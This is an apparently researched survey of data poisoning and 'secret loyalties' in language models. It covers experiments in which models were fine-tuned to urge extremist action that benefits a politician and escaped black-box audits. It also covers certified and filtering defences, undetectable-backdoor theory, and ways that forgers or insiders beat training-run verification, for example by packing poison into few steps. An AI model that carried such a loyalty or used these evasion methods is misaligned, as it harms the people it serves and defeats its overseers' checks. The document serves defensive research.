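An attacker who plants a triggered backdoor chooses the trigger and the model's response in advance. A fully developed secret loyalty specifies only whom the model will serve and leaves the model to determine when and how to act. Testers would then have no fixed trigger or single action to look for.

Lamerton and Roger trained models that fall between the two. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some of these, a user held extreme views and would benefit a certain politician by acting on them, and the model encouraged the user to act. In the others, the user showed no such views or a different politician would benefit, and the model refused.

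The trained models encouraged harmful action in about 70% of new conversations of the intended kind, regardless of model size. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views didn't fit and at most 1% of those about other politicians. The loyalty persisted when roughly the same number of poisoned examples was mixed with more clean data. The rate was 62% when poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the data, 65% at 6.25% and 56% at 3.125%.

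However, the loyalty took the full 60,000 conversations to train. Lamerton and Roger also trained a 7-billion-weight model to give one fixed response to one fixed phrase, and it did so every time after about 900 examples. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs therefore seems to rise steeply with the complexity of the behaviour.

The auditors in this experiment could talk to the models but not look inside them. They tried five techniques, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. None found anything when the auditors knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of user would trigger it. Once they knew the politician's name, the best result was 17%, from direct questioning of the 7-billion-weight model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, could not reliably tell trained models from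 untrained ones until it had both pieces of information. Even then the comparison was hard to interpret, because the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of its audits.

Inspecting the data worked better. A language model rated how concerning each conversation was in random samples of 100. At 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three was. These numbers are tiny, but finding one poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation. However, the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, and the kind of data that Draganov and colleagues produced would be much harder for a monitor to detect.

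### Disagreement over how serious the threat is

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper by Lamerton, Roger, Draganov, Banerjee and others, urges researchers to make secret loyalties a priority. It argues that public scrutiny and market pressure can deal with a bias that a company admits to, but not with one that somebody has designed to escape notice. It also mentions a deployed model, Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. Its developer, xAI, said this was unintended, and there is no evidence that anyone planted the behavior.

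Defenders have some advantages. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender examines the data and the finished model. A secret loyalty also needs a beneficiary, and the plausible candidates are a limited set of governments, executives and other insiders, so auditors can test for each one by name. Models from different companies are unlikely to share the same loyalty, so they could check each other's work, unless one attacker has compromised several companies or one company's models are far more capable than the rest.

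Testing candidates by name can miss a loyalty. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors who knew the politician but not the circumstances still missed it most of the time. Covering both means testing every combination, which takes 20,000 audits for 25 candidates, 40 possible circumstances and 20 audits per pair.

A more basic doubt is whether poisoned data alone can create a broad loyalty. In the experiments above, the models learned fixed responses, preferences, personas or one kind of harmful advice. None had to work out how to serve somebody in an unfamiliar situation, weigh the risk of discovery and stay loyal through further training. Sceptics expect that teaching all this would take much more data, which filters would be more likely to catch. Others reply that a capable model already knows who the powerful people are, what they want and how a disloyal employee behaves, so the poisoned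 data would only have to connect these pieces of knowledge. The bird-name results give this reply some support, although adopting a persona is much simpler than carrying out a strategy.

Some developers use a document of written principles to generate or grade large amounts of post-training data. An insider who altered a few sentences in it could influence all of that data. This may be easier than planting examples because it requires changing only one file, but a reviewer who compared the file with its previous version could read the change in plain English.

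## Training methods that resist poisoned data

A developer that can't keep every poisoned document out of its data can limit the damage in two ways. It can train so that a handful of documents has little influence on the result, or it can look for the poison and remove it. The first approach has produced certified defences, which are training methods with a proof that a stated amount of poison can't change a given output. The second takes less compute and works well against known attacks but offers few guarantees.

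### Voting among separately trained models

The best-known certified defence comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps.

1. A hash function assigns every training example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding a poisoned example can't move any of the others.
2. The developer trains k models, each on a single part. Training must be fully repeatable, with a fixed order and a fixed random seed, so that an untouched part always produces the same model.
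3. All k models answer each question, and the most common answer wins.

A poisoned example lands in one part, so it can change only one vote. At worst, that model switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is safe against

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

added examples. The brackets mean rounding down, and the formula assumes that the leading answer wins ties. If seven of nine models give one answer and two give another, r is 2. Two poisoned examples can only bring the vote to 5–4, but a third can reverse it.

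Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. For the vote to be safe against that many, the leading answer must beat the runner-up by 500 votes. This takes 500 models if they all agree, or 1,000 if 70% vote for the leading answer and 20% for the runner-up.

Dividing Llama's 15.6 trillion training tokens among 500 models would leave each with about 31 billion. At 20 tokens per weight, the ratio Souly and colleagues used for half of their models, that suits a model with about 1.6 billion weights, 260 times smaller than Llama. A vote among 500 models of that size is unlikely to match what one large model can do.

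Splitting the training data lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on how hard the task is. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column of the table shows how many added or deleted examples the vote could provably withstand on at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
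|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

A model can learn a fair amount about digits from 50 images. On the photographs, splitting the data further lowered accuracy and also weakened the guarantee, because weak models disagree and the gap in votes shrinks. Writing text is surely more like classifying photographs than digits.

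Voting schemes may not have much room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If that is right, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible, provided the individual models learn from as little data as possible.

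Researchers have still found improvements within that factor. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models in a structured way. Another variant holds a run-off between the two leading answers, in which the models that voted for neither choose one of them.

Another improvement is to replace the proof's most pessimistic assumption, that one bad example is enough to change a model's vote. If it took 250 poisoned documents to corrupt each model, overturning a unanimous vote of 500 models would take about 62,500 documents. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand and adds this to the proof. On CIFAR-10, ten models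 certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 models certified the old way. But the exact calculation is for networks of unlimited width and covers only changed labels, not new documents.

A single model can also be certified. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) track the range of values that each weight could have reached under any permitted change to the data. If every model within those ranges gives the same answer, no permitted change could have altered it. But the ranges widen during training. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, they become too wide to be useful after a few iterations, especially when there are more than two possible answers, and researchers have tried the method only on small networks.

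### Certificates for language models

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and a change to one token affects all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, address this by having an ensemble of models vote on each token and add the winner to the text before voting on the next. They define two guarantees. Stability means the poisoned data can't change the text at all, up to a certain length. Validity means it can't cause a particular harmful output. Validity is usually the guarantee that matters, since most changes of wording are harmless.

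In their largest experiment, they split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2, an open model with 1 billion weights, on each. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to obtain a different valid tool call. The highest possible threshold with 500 models is 250. Running all the models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, although running them in parallel would remove the delay.

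The guarantees were much weaker for open-ended text. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of three small models on human preferences between answers. With one poisoned example, plain voting guaranteed only about the first six tokens, and a run-off guaranteed about eight. With nine poisoned examples, even the run-off guaranteed only about one token. Actual attacks did less damage than these guarantees allow for. When they poisoned 10% of the preference data to plant mentions of a target such as Tesla, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and at most 6% against the vote.

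*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting can also protect against backdoors, because the guarantee applies to each prompt separately, including prompts that contain a trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check such prompts in advance, but the system could count the votes as it writes each answer and warn the user when the vote is close.

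The proof covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 tool-using models started from the same pretrained OLMo-2, so they would all inherit any backdoor planted in pretraining. That makes the method more promising for small, separate components than for a whole frontier model. The safety classifiers that Bowers and colleagues backdoored with about 32 examples are such components, since each answers a single yes-or-no question. Withstanding 32 poisoned examples would take at least 64 classifiers, each trained on about 500 of the 33,000 examples in their larger dataset. Classifiers trained on so little data might be less accurate, but the developer could measure that before deciding whether to use the method.

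### Filtering out suspicious examples

Filtering methods are meant to find poisoned examples before they do any harm. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, applies spectral filtering to training examples instead of workers' gradients. It looks for outliers among a trained model's internal representations of the examples. SPECTRE, from 2021, improves the method with more robust statistics. SEVER, which Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, trains a model, discards the examples whose gradients are outliers, and trains again. Levine and Feizi note that SEVER provably produces a model close to one trained on clean data, but only under assumptions about how the clean data are distributed.

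One of the best recent results on language models comes from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*. Their filter scores each example separately, so it doesn't need a clean majority for comparison. For each example, it computes the gradient of the model's last layer, which is a large matrix, and finds the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆. These measure how strongly the gradient acts in its main directions. The filter divides each by their total to get shares pⱼ, and computes

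H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.

H is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples have a higher H. Their explanation is that a poisoned example trains the model on both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger, which spreads the example's gradient over more directions.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-and-answer datasets, using four kinds of trigger and poisoning 10% of the examples. Without a defence, the backdoors worked between 50% and 99.5% of the time. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the backdoors never worked. It also caught every poisoned example when the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 90%, and when the researchers designed attacks to evade it. On one of the four datasets, more than 40% of the examples it discarded were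 clean.

This was an easy test in one respect. A simple text search would have found the poisoned answers, because they all ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. The filter also has not been tested on pretraining data, where poison can be far rarer. The poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model was about 6,000 times smaller than the smallest share Zhao and colleagues tested.

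Running a 7-billion-weight model over all of Llama's data would add less than 2% to the computation needed for training, which would be manageable. False alarms would be the bigger problem. At 1,000 tokens per document, Llama's data would amount to 15.6 billion documents, and a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag 156 million. The developer could train without these documents, but nobody could read them all to check whether 250 belonged to an attack.

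Attackers who know how a filter works have often beaten it. *TraceGuard* (2026) cites attacks from 2020 to 2023 that shrank the differences filters relied on and still succeeded. It recommends looking for features that an attacker can't hide without weakening the attack.

Draganov and colleagues tested four older filters, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, on data that gave GPT-4.1 Mini a hidden preference. After spectral signatures was used to filter the data, the model still named the target 72% of the time for Catholicism, 78% for Ronald Reagan, 65% for Stalin and 36% for the United Kingdom. Removing a random 10% of the examples worked at least as well, giving rates of 66%, 78%, 59% and 36%. These filters look for a minority of examples that stand out, but every example in this experiment was poisoned. The result suggests that the filters may fail on data from a single compromised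 source, but it is weaker evidence about how they handle a few bad documents among many good ones.

### Tracing the poison and training it away

If a model has already behaved badly, a developer can ask which training examples were responsible. Influence-based tracing estimates this by comparing gradients. In a common version, the influence of a training example z on an output y is

influence(z, y) = Σ η · ∇L(z) · ∇L(y),

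where the sum runs over saved checkpoints, η is the step size and L is the loss. A large positive value means that training on z pushed the weights in a direction that made y more likely. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to declines in a model's safety. Full gradients for a large model take up so much memory that practical versions have to compress them heavily.

Tracing starts from a bad output, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. It might also flag clean examples as poisoned. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, poisoned lists of numbers created a backdoor only alongside clean ones, and a trace might lead to both.

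Another option is to continue training on clean data in the hope that the backdoor fades, but the evidence for this is mixed. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied weakened slowly under further training, while safety training failed to remove the one in *Sleeper Agents*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who controls training can build a backdoor that survives further gradient-based training.

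### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A more fundamental result in the same paper is that some backdoors are undetectable. If certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no test that runs in a realistic time can tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

One of the constructions works for any model, as long as the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Suppose a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves loans. The company adds a component that approves any application whose least important digits contain a valid digital signature for the rest of it. Only someone with the company's secret key can produce such a signature, so the bank's tests will never find an application that the backdoored and clean models treat differently. Someone who examined the weights might notice the extra component, though.

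A second construction can withstand a full inspection of the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the normal training program on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. These look random but contain a pattern that only the trainer knows, and finding it would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. This result covers much simpler models, either networks with a single hidden layer or models that pass their input through a fixed random layer, known as random Fourier features, and train only what comes after it.

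Later papers have extended the theory, as the table shows.

| Construction | What the tester can see | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures (2022) | Answers only | Any |
| Tampered random numbers (2022) | Weights and training data | Random Fourier features; networks with one hidden layer |
| Program obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) | Weights | Many networks, including language models, but far too inefficient to use |
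| Tampered first layer (2026) | Weights, with unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet three conditions |

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) presents the newest of these. The backdoor is a secret change that the trainer can add to any input, making the input very different while barely affecting the model's output. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The paper also identifies a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions that survive inspection, which is that people without the key could find equally harmful inputs.

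Neither of the results that rely on tampered randomness applies to an ordinary language model, because it has many layers and training changes the first one too. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the obfuscation that would extend the theory to language models is still impractical. The theorems therefore don't prove that anyone could hide a backdoor in today's models from an inspector who has the weights, but they do show that testing a model's answers can't, in general, guarantee that it has no backdoor.

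A developer could have several people generate the random numbers jointly. An insider acting alone then couldn't plant either kind of backdoor that relies on tampering with them.

### Replies to the impossibility results

A developer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows that this is possible when the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. For example, suppose the correct answer is a linear function, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To evaluate a suspicious input x, the developer picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Even if an attacker chose x, each input the model receives looks random and is very unlikely to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each attempt fails at most 2% of the time, and a majority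 vote over many attempts almost never fails.

The method doesn't require access to the weights, but it depends on the structure of the task. If the task is to write a program or summarise a report, it's hard to see what could replace the linear formula.

Christiano and colleagues asked in 2024 when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. In their model, the attacker changes a function's output at one randomly chosen input and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender examines the function and an input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. Efficient detection is possible for every class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, and for some classes that may be harder to learn, such as decision trees of moderate size. If program obfuscation is secure, efficient detection is impossible for general programs of moderate size, because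 the attacker can scramble the program to hide the change.

Kaneko (2026) replies in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data can't choose the function directly. The model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, using the labels on the poisoned examples. Anyone with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

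Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the secret was a much more complex key.

This result is reassuring about one kind of attacker, but it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. A developer that kept all its training data would have the attacker's examples but wouldn't know which they were. The result also doesn't cover insiders who can alter the weights or the random numbers, or poisoned inputs optimised using knowledge of the secret rule.

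### A research programme organised by security

Much depends on what the attacker can access, so *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) sorts research into three situations according to how much security the developer can provide. The note is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

| | Nobody can swap the deployed model | Developer audits the finished model | Tamper-proof record of all training data | Suggested share of extra research effort |
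|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 40% |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No | About 55% |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No | About 5% |

Forethought suspects that frontier developers are currently in the position of Plan C, where an attacker doesn't need to poison the training data because it would be easier to replace the deployed model with an unaudited, disloyal one. Better training methods can't prevent that, which is why Plan C gets little of the effort. Plan A is the safest and the long-term goal, but research on Plan B is more urgent because a developer that builds superhuman AI within a few years may have only Plan B in place.

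For Plans A and B, the note proposes a contest between two teams. The defenders settle on their filters and audits in advance, and the attackers try to get a harmful model past them. If the attackers fail, they are allowed to do more, such as add large amounts of poisoned data, test it against the defences or examine the partly trained model. Once they succeed, the defenders improve their methods, and if that isn't enough, the teams look for the cheapest extra security measure that would let the defenders win.

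The note also lists untested ideas for removing a backdoor whose password the defenders don't know. They could plant ten passwords of their own and train the model to ignore them, in the hope that it would ignore the attacker's too. Or they could train the model to obey a master password that overrides all the others, and then include that password in every prompt.

Forethought presents this as a rough note, and at least one of its assumptions looks optimistic. It suggests that questioning a model could probably reveal a secret loyalty today, but Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed to find even a narrow one.

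### Who runs the filter

All of these methods assume that the person operating them is honest, but a dishonest operator would have different opportunities with each.

| Method | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|
| Voting among models | Alter the code or pretrained model that all the voters share, or miscount the votes |
| Filtering | Exempt chosen examples, or add poison after the filter has run |
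| Tracing | Delete examples or checkpoints from the records |
| Training on clean data | Poison the "clean" data, or edit the weights afterwards |
| Removal without detection | Pass on the model's original answer instead of the corrected one |

The methods differ more when the attacker knows how the defence works but can't change it. The proofs for voting hold even if the attacker knows the data, the settings and the training procedure, but filters have no such protection. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers stealing engineers' passwords at an AI company, working out what its filters let through, and flooding public code repositories with poisoned data that would pass them. Forethought suggests restricting knowledge of the filter to a few employees. That would help against outsiders and most insiders, but not against whoever wrote the filter.

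Removal without detection needs only the model's answers, so an outside organisation could do it without seeing the weights. The developer could also give the filter to a team that has no access to the training code. But even a filter that is run honestly helps only if training then uses the filtered data, and an insider who can write to the storage system could swap the files after filtering.

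## Checking a run by repeating selected steps

An insider who swaps the training files after filtering leaves the developer with a clean dataset on paper and a poisoned model. The developer can catch the swap if the run keeps a record of what went into each step, and if somebody later repeats some of the steps to find out whether the record is true. Most proposals for doing this follow the same scheme:

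1. Before training, the trainer commits to the declared procedure: the code, the settings, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, the machines save checkpoints at intervals and note which examples went into each step. The trainer publishes hashes of these records.
3. Once the trainer can no longer change the records, a verifier picks some intervals at random.
4. For each chosen interval, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the steps with the declared code and data, and compares the outcome with the next checkpoint on record.

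The verifier must choose the intervals after the trainer has committed to the records. A trainer who knew the choice in advance could run those intervals honestly and tamper with the rest.

Repeating 1% of the steps takes about 1% of the training computation, which most developers could manage. Storage is a bigger obstacle. Saving Llama's 810 gigabytes of weights after each of about a million steps would take 810 petabytes. Practical schemes save checkpoints less often, or record something much smaller than the weights.

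### Why a replay never matches exactly

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) applied this scheme to neural networks, mainly to settle disputes over ownership. A thief who steals a model gets the final weights but not the record of how they were trained. They also suggested using the scheme to check the workers in distributed training.

Their verifier couldn't require an exact match, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the operations. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits than this, but they add up huge numbers of values, and the order can vary between chips and even between two runs on the same chip.

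Each replayed step therefore ends at slightly different weights, and later steps enlarge the difference. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier. When they repeated single steps, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and order of examples, the error was 96% of that distance.

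The verifier replays short intervals and accepts any result within a distance δ of the recorded checkpoint. To save work, Jia and colleagues checked only the intervals with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because they expected a made-up history to contain large jumps.

### How forgers used the tolerance

A tolerance wide enough to absorb rounding errors can also let a forgery pass. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021) describes how a thief could invent a training history for a stolen model. The thief picks random starting weights and records closely spaced points on a straight line from them to the stolen weights as checkpoints. The thief then alters the training examples until their gradients are almost zero. When the verifier replays an interval, the weights hardly move from the first checkpoint. The second checkpoint is less than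 the tolerance δ away, so the replay passes.

Fang, Jia and colleagues found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that this attack worked only if the verifier allowed long intervals and a loose tolerance. They also found a much simpler forgery, in which the thief declares a learning rate (the step size η) close to zero. The weights then barely change during replay, whatever the data, so the thief can fill in the data records at random. Forging a step this way takes less computation than running the model once, and the forged history passed even when the verifier checked every interval.

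The tolerance in these tests was 0.8% of the distance between two independently trained models. A forger who moved that far in each interval could cover the whole distance in 125 intervals, and the run was 78,000 steps long.

Fang and colleagues' second attack exploited the rule for choosing which intervals to check. If the verifier checks the five largest updates in each pass through the data, the forger computes five large updates honestly and invents smaller ones for the rest, so the verifier sees only the honest five. Choosing intervals at random after the trainer has committed prevents this, because the forger can no longer control which ones the verifier checks.

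For the tolerance, they suggested a limit that depends on the size of the update. If g is the recorded change in the weights and g′ is the change in the replay, the verifier accepts only if

‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

In the forgeries, g′ is almost zero, so the difference is larger than g′ and the forgeries fail the check. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it stops all possible attacks.

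Unlike a thief, an insider at an AI developer wants to change a real run. The declared settings would normally stop him from setting the learning rate to zero, but a fixed tolerance δ would help him too, because he could move the weights by up to δ in a direction of his choice at every checkpoint.

### Removing the differences or measuring them

One response is to make training fully repeatable, so that the verifier can set δ to zero. When Jia and colleagues tried PyTorch's settings for this in 2021, training became much slower and accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. The replay error for the whole run fell only from 96% to 57% on the smaller of two models and didn't fall at all on the larger. The technology has since improved, and ByteDance now gets repeatable training with almost no overhead.

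A developer with spare machines of the same type can therefore probably demand an exact match. An outside verifier with different chips can do so only if the trainer also records how each calculation was rounded. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate in *OVIG* that a method using such records would have 4.75 times the verification overhead of their own and require about 1,150 times as much storage.

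In OVIG, Su and colleagues measure how much honest replays differ and reject any larger difference. The method is for organisations that pay another company to fine-tune a model. Before the job starts, someone runs a short stretch of honest training, replays it on several kinds of GPU and records how far the gradients differ. These measurements set a separate limit for each of several percentiles of the difference, such as the median and the 90th percentile. Su and colleagues then tripled all the limits as a safety margin.

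The training company saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, an interval called the stride. A committee of verifiers later replays a random 5% of the intervals. For each one, it computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once at the weights recorded at the end of the interval and once at the weights from its own replay, and checks that the differences between the two gradients are within set limits. This reveals more than a single distance between the two sets of weights, which can hide a deliberate change to a small number of them.

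Su and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who knew the limits. To change the model's answer on a chosen example, the attacker added a second gradient to the normal one and made it as strong as the check allowed. The targets were 100 examples on which the model was nearly undecided. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights.

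| Check | Checkpoint every step | Every 100 steps | Every 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| OVIG | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without a check, the attack succeeded 86% of the time. OVIG also caught every case in the tests of misconduct that reduced computation, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or using lower precision than agreed. When the committee checked single steps, changing one word or word fragment in the input typically produced gradient differences about 700 times the limit. The highest rate of false rejections for honest work was 1.1%, which occurred when the limits came from a different dataset.

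The checks would add an estimated 14.3% to the computation for a million-step fine-tuning job that trains only 25 million of the model's weights with plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent has no optimizer state to attack, but frontier developers use optimizers that have one, such as AdamW. AdamW divides each update by √v, where v is a stored running average of the squared gradient. If an attacker divides v for one weight by 100, the next update to that weight will be about ten times as large, even though the gradient has not changed. OVIG's procedure compares optimizer states, but Su and colleagues place attacks on those states outside the scope of their paper.

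For a run like Llama's, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps would produce about 500 checkpoints. With the optimizer state included, they would take up about 1.2 petabytes at two bytes per number. A big developer could store that, but few outsiders could repeat the training between checkpoints. The run used 128 copies of the model in parallel, so a verifier with enough processors for one copy would take about a quarter as long as the whole original run to repeat a single interval between checkpoints. Checking 5% of the intervals would take more than six times as long as the run.

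### Recording every step

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check training data that repeats much less of the training. Language models are briefly unusually good at predicting examples they have just trained on. A verifier with the checkpoints and the declared data can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows this effect on the examples that the trainer says came just before it. If the trainer secretly left out a large part of the declared data, the effect will be missing.

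This test is weak against added data because it looks only for signs of the declared examples. If an insider adds 250 undeclared documents, the model will still show signs of the declared ones, and the run will pass. Liu and Sharma (2026) confirmed in *Training Witnesses* that the test detects added data poorly. When Su and colleagues tried a version of it against their targeted attack, the attack succeeded 86% of the time, the same rate as with no check.

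Liu and Sharma's own system keeps a record of every step, without storing the full weights each time.

1. Before a step, the system records a hash of the batch, a short summary of the weights called a sketch, and a hash of the optimizer state. After the step, it records the new sketch and the new optimizer hash.
2. Each record includes the hash of the previous record and a signature from a key that the system uses only once. Anyone who changes an old record breaks the chain.
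3. The system computes a random number from the finished record. In one case out of a hundred, this number tells it to repeat the step. It then compares the sketch, the optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
4. An outside verifier checks the signatures and the chain, and confirms that the final model matches its recorded sketch.

To make a sketch, the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns. Suppose a row of the weight matrix is (5, 1, 4) and the random matrix has a single column, (1, 2, 3). The row's sketch is 5×1 + 1×2 + 4×3 = 19. Changing any one weight changes the total, but an attacker who adds 2 to the first weight and subtracts 1 from the second still gets 19. With l columns, an attacker must alter at least l + 1 weights in a row to keep its sketch unchanged, so adding columns makes it more likely that the one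 randomly chosen weight will expose the change.

That likelihood can be tiny. If a sketch had 100 columns, an attacker could hide a change in 101 weights of a model with 2 billion. The random weight would be one of them about once in 20 million tries, and the system repeats only 1% of the steps. The proof therefore guarantees very little against an attacker who designs changes around the sketch, which is public. The sketch did much better in practice. When Liu and Sharma tried to alter the behaviour of a model with 100 million weights while keeping its sketch the same, the check detected every altered model. Rounding probably makes it hard to cancel a change exactly.

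The system was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, trained on two GPUs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. At that rate, a 60-day run would take about 71 days. Nobody has yet tried it on thousands of GPUs.

The outside verifier does so little work because it doesn't repeat any steps itself. The trainer's own machines repeat the selected steps, and the system then deletes the data needed to repeat them again. The verifier therefore has to rely on the attestor, the program that signs the records. Liu and Sharma scrambled the attestor's code to stop people from extracting its keys or changing what it does, and they assume that a trainer who controls the machine can't get around this.

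They have little evidence for that assumption. They gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, which failed to produce a convincing false record in eight hours, but they didn't commission a full professional audit. An insider with administrator rights could study the software for months. The attestor could also run inside a system that produces a cryptographic proof of each calculation, or on hardware that signs a statement of what it is running, but both options have drawbacks.

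### What random checks catch

Suppose a verifier repeats each step with probability p, an attacker alters k steps, and a replay always exposes an altered step. The chance of catching the attacker is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k altered steps escape. With p = 1%, as in Liu and Sharma's tests, the chances are as follows.

| Altered steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
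| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 25 | 22% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |
| 459 | 99% |

For Souly and colleagues' simple backdoor, 250 undeclared documents are enough. If an insider spreads them across 250 steps, the verifier has a 92% chance of catching him, but the chance falls to 1% if he puts them all in one step. They would easily fit in one step, because at 1,000 tokens each they would make up less than 2% of one of Llama's batches.

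A model might not learn the backdoor from a single step, and Souly and colleagues' main experiment doesn't settle this because they scattered their documents at random. But the attacker could instead put ten documents in each of 25 steps, and he would then escape detection 78% of the time.

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of added, removed and substituted data at the levels that earlier work found effective for poisoning. But they spread their attacks evenly over the run, which is the easiest pattern for random checks to catch. An attacker who knows how the system works would concentrate the poison in as few steps as possible.

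Checking whole intervals instead of individual steps makes it easier for an attacker to escape detection. A million-step job with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps has 500 intervals, and OVIG's committee would replay 25 of them. An attacker who alters 250 steps within one interval has a 95% chance of escaping, and 250 consecutive steps are probably more than enough to plant a backdoor. If the committee checked individual steps at the same 5% rate, it would almost certainly catch him. Saving fewer checkpoints therefore weakens security, even when the comparison at the end of each interval is perfect.

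*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula with experiments on very small models of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In one test, a dishonest scientist skipped the last 10% of training and invented the records for it. The verifier replayed ten random segments of 50 steps each. Under the formula, up to 35% of such runs should escape detection, and between 31% and 47% did, depending on the type of model. Replaying 29 segments would catch at least 95% of them. But an attacker who altered only one segment would have been caught between 1.5% and 12% of the time.

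SciCheck also has a statistical test, which compares the submitted run's gradients with those of a reference run that the verifier trains. It reliably caught attackers who reversed the signs of many gradients. But when the scientist invented records by copying genuine statistics and adding a little noise, none of the statistical detectors did much better than chance. The reference run also made verification take 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, which rules out this test for a frontier model.

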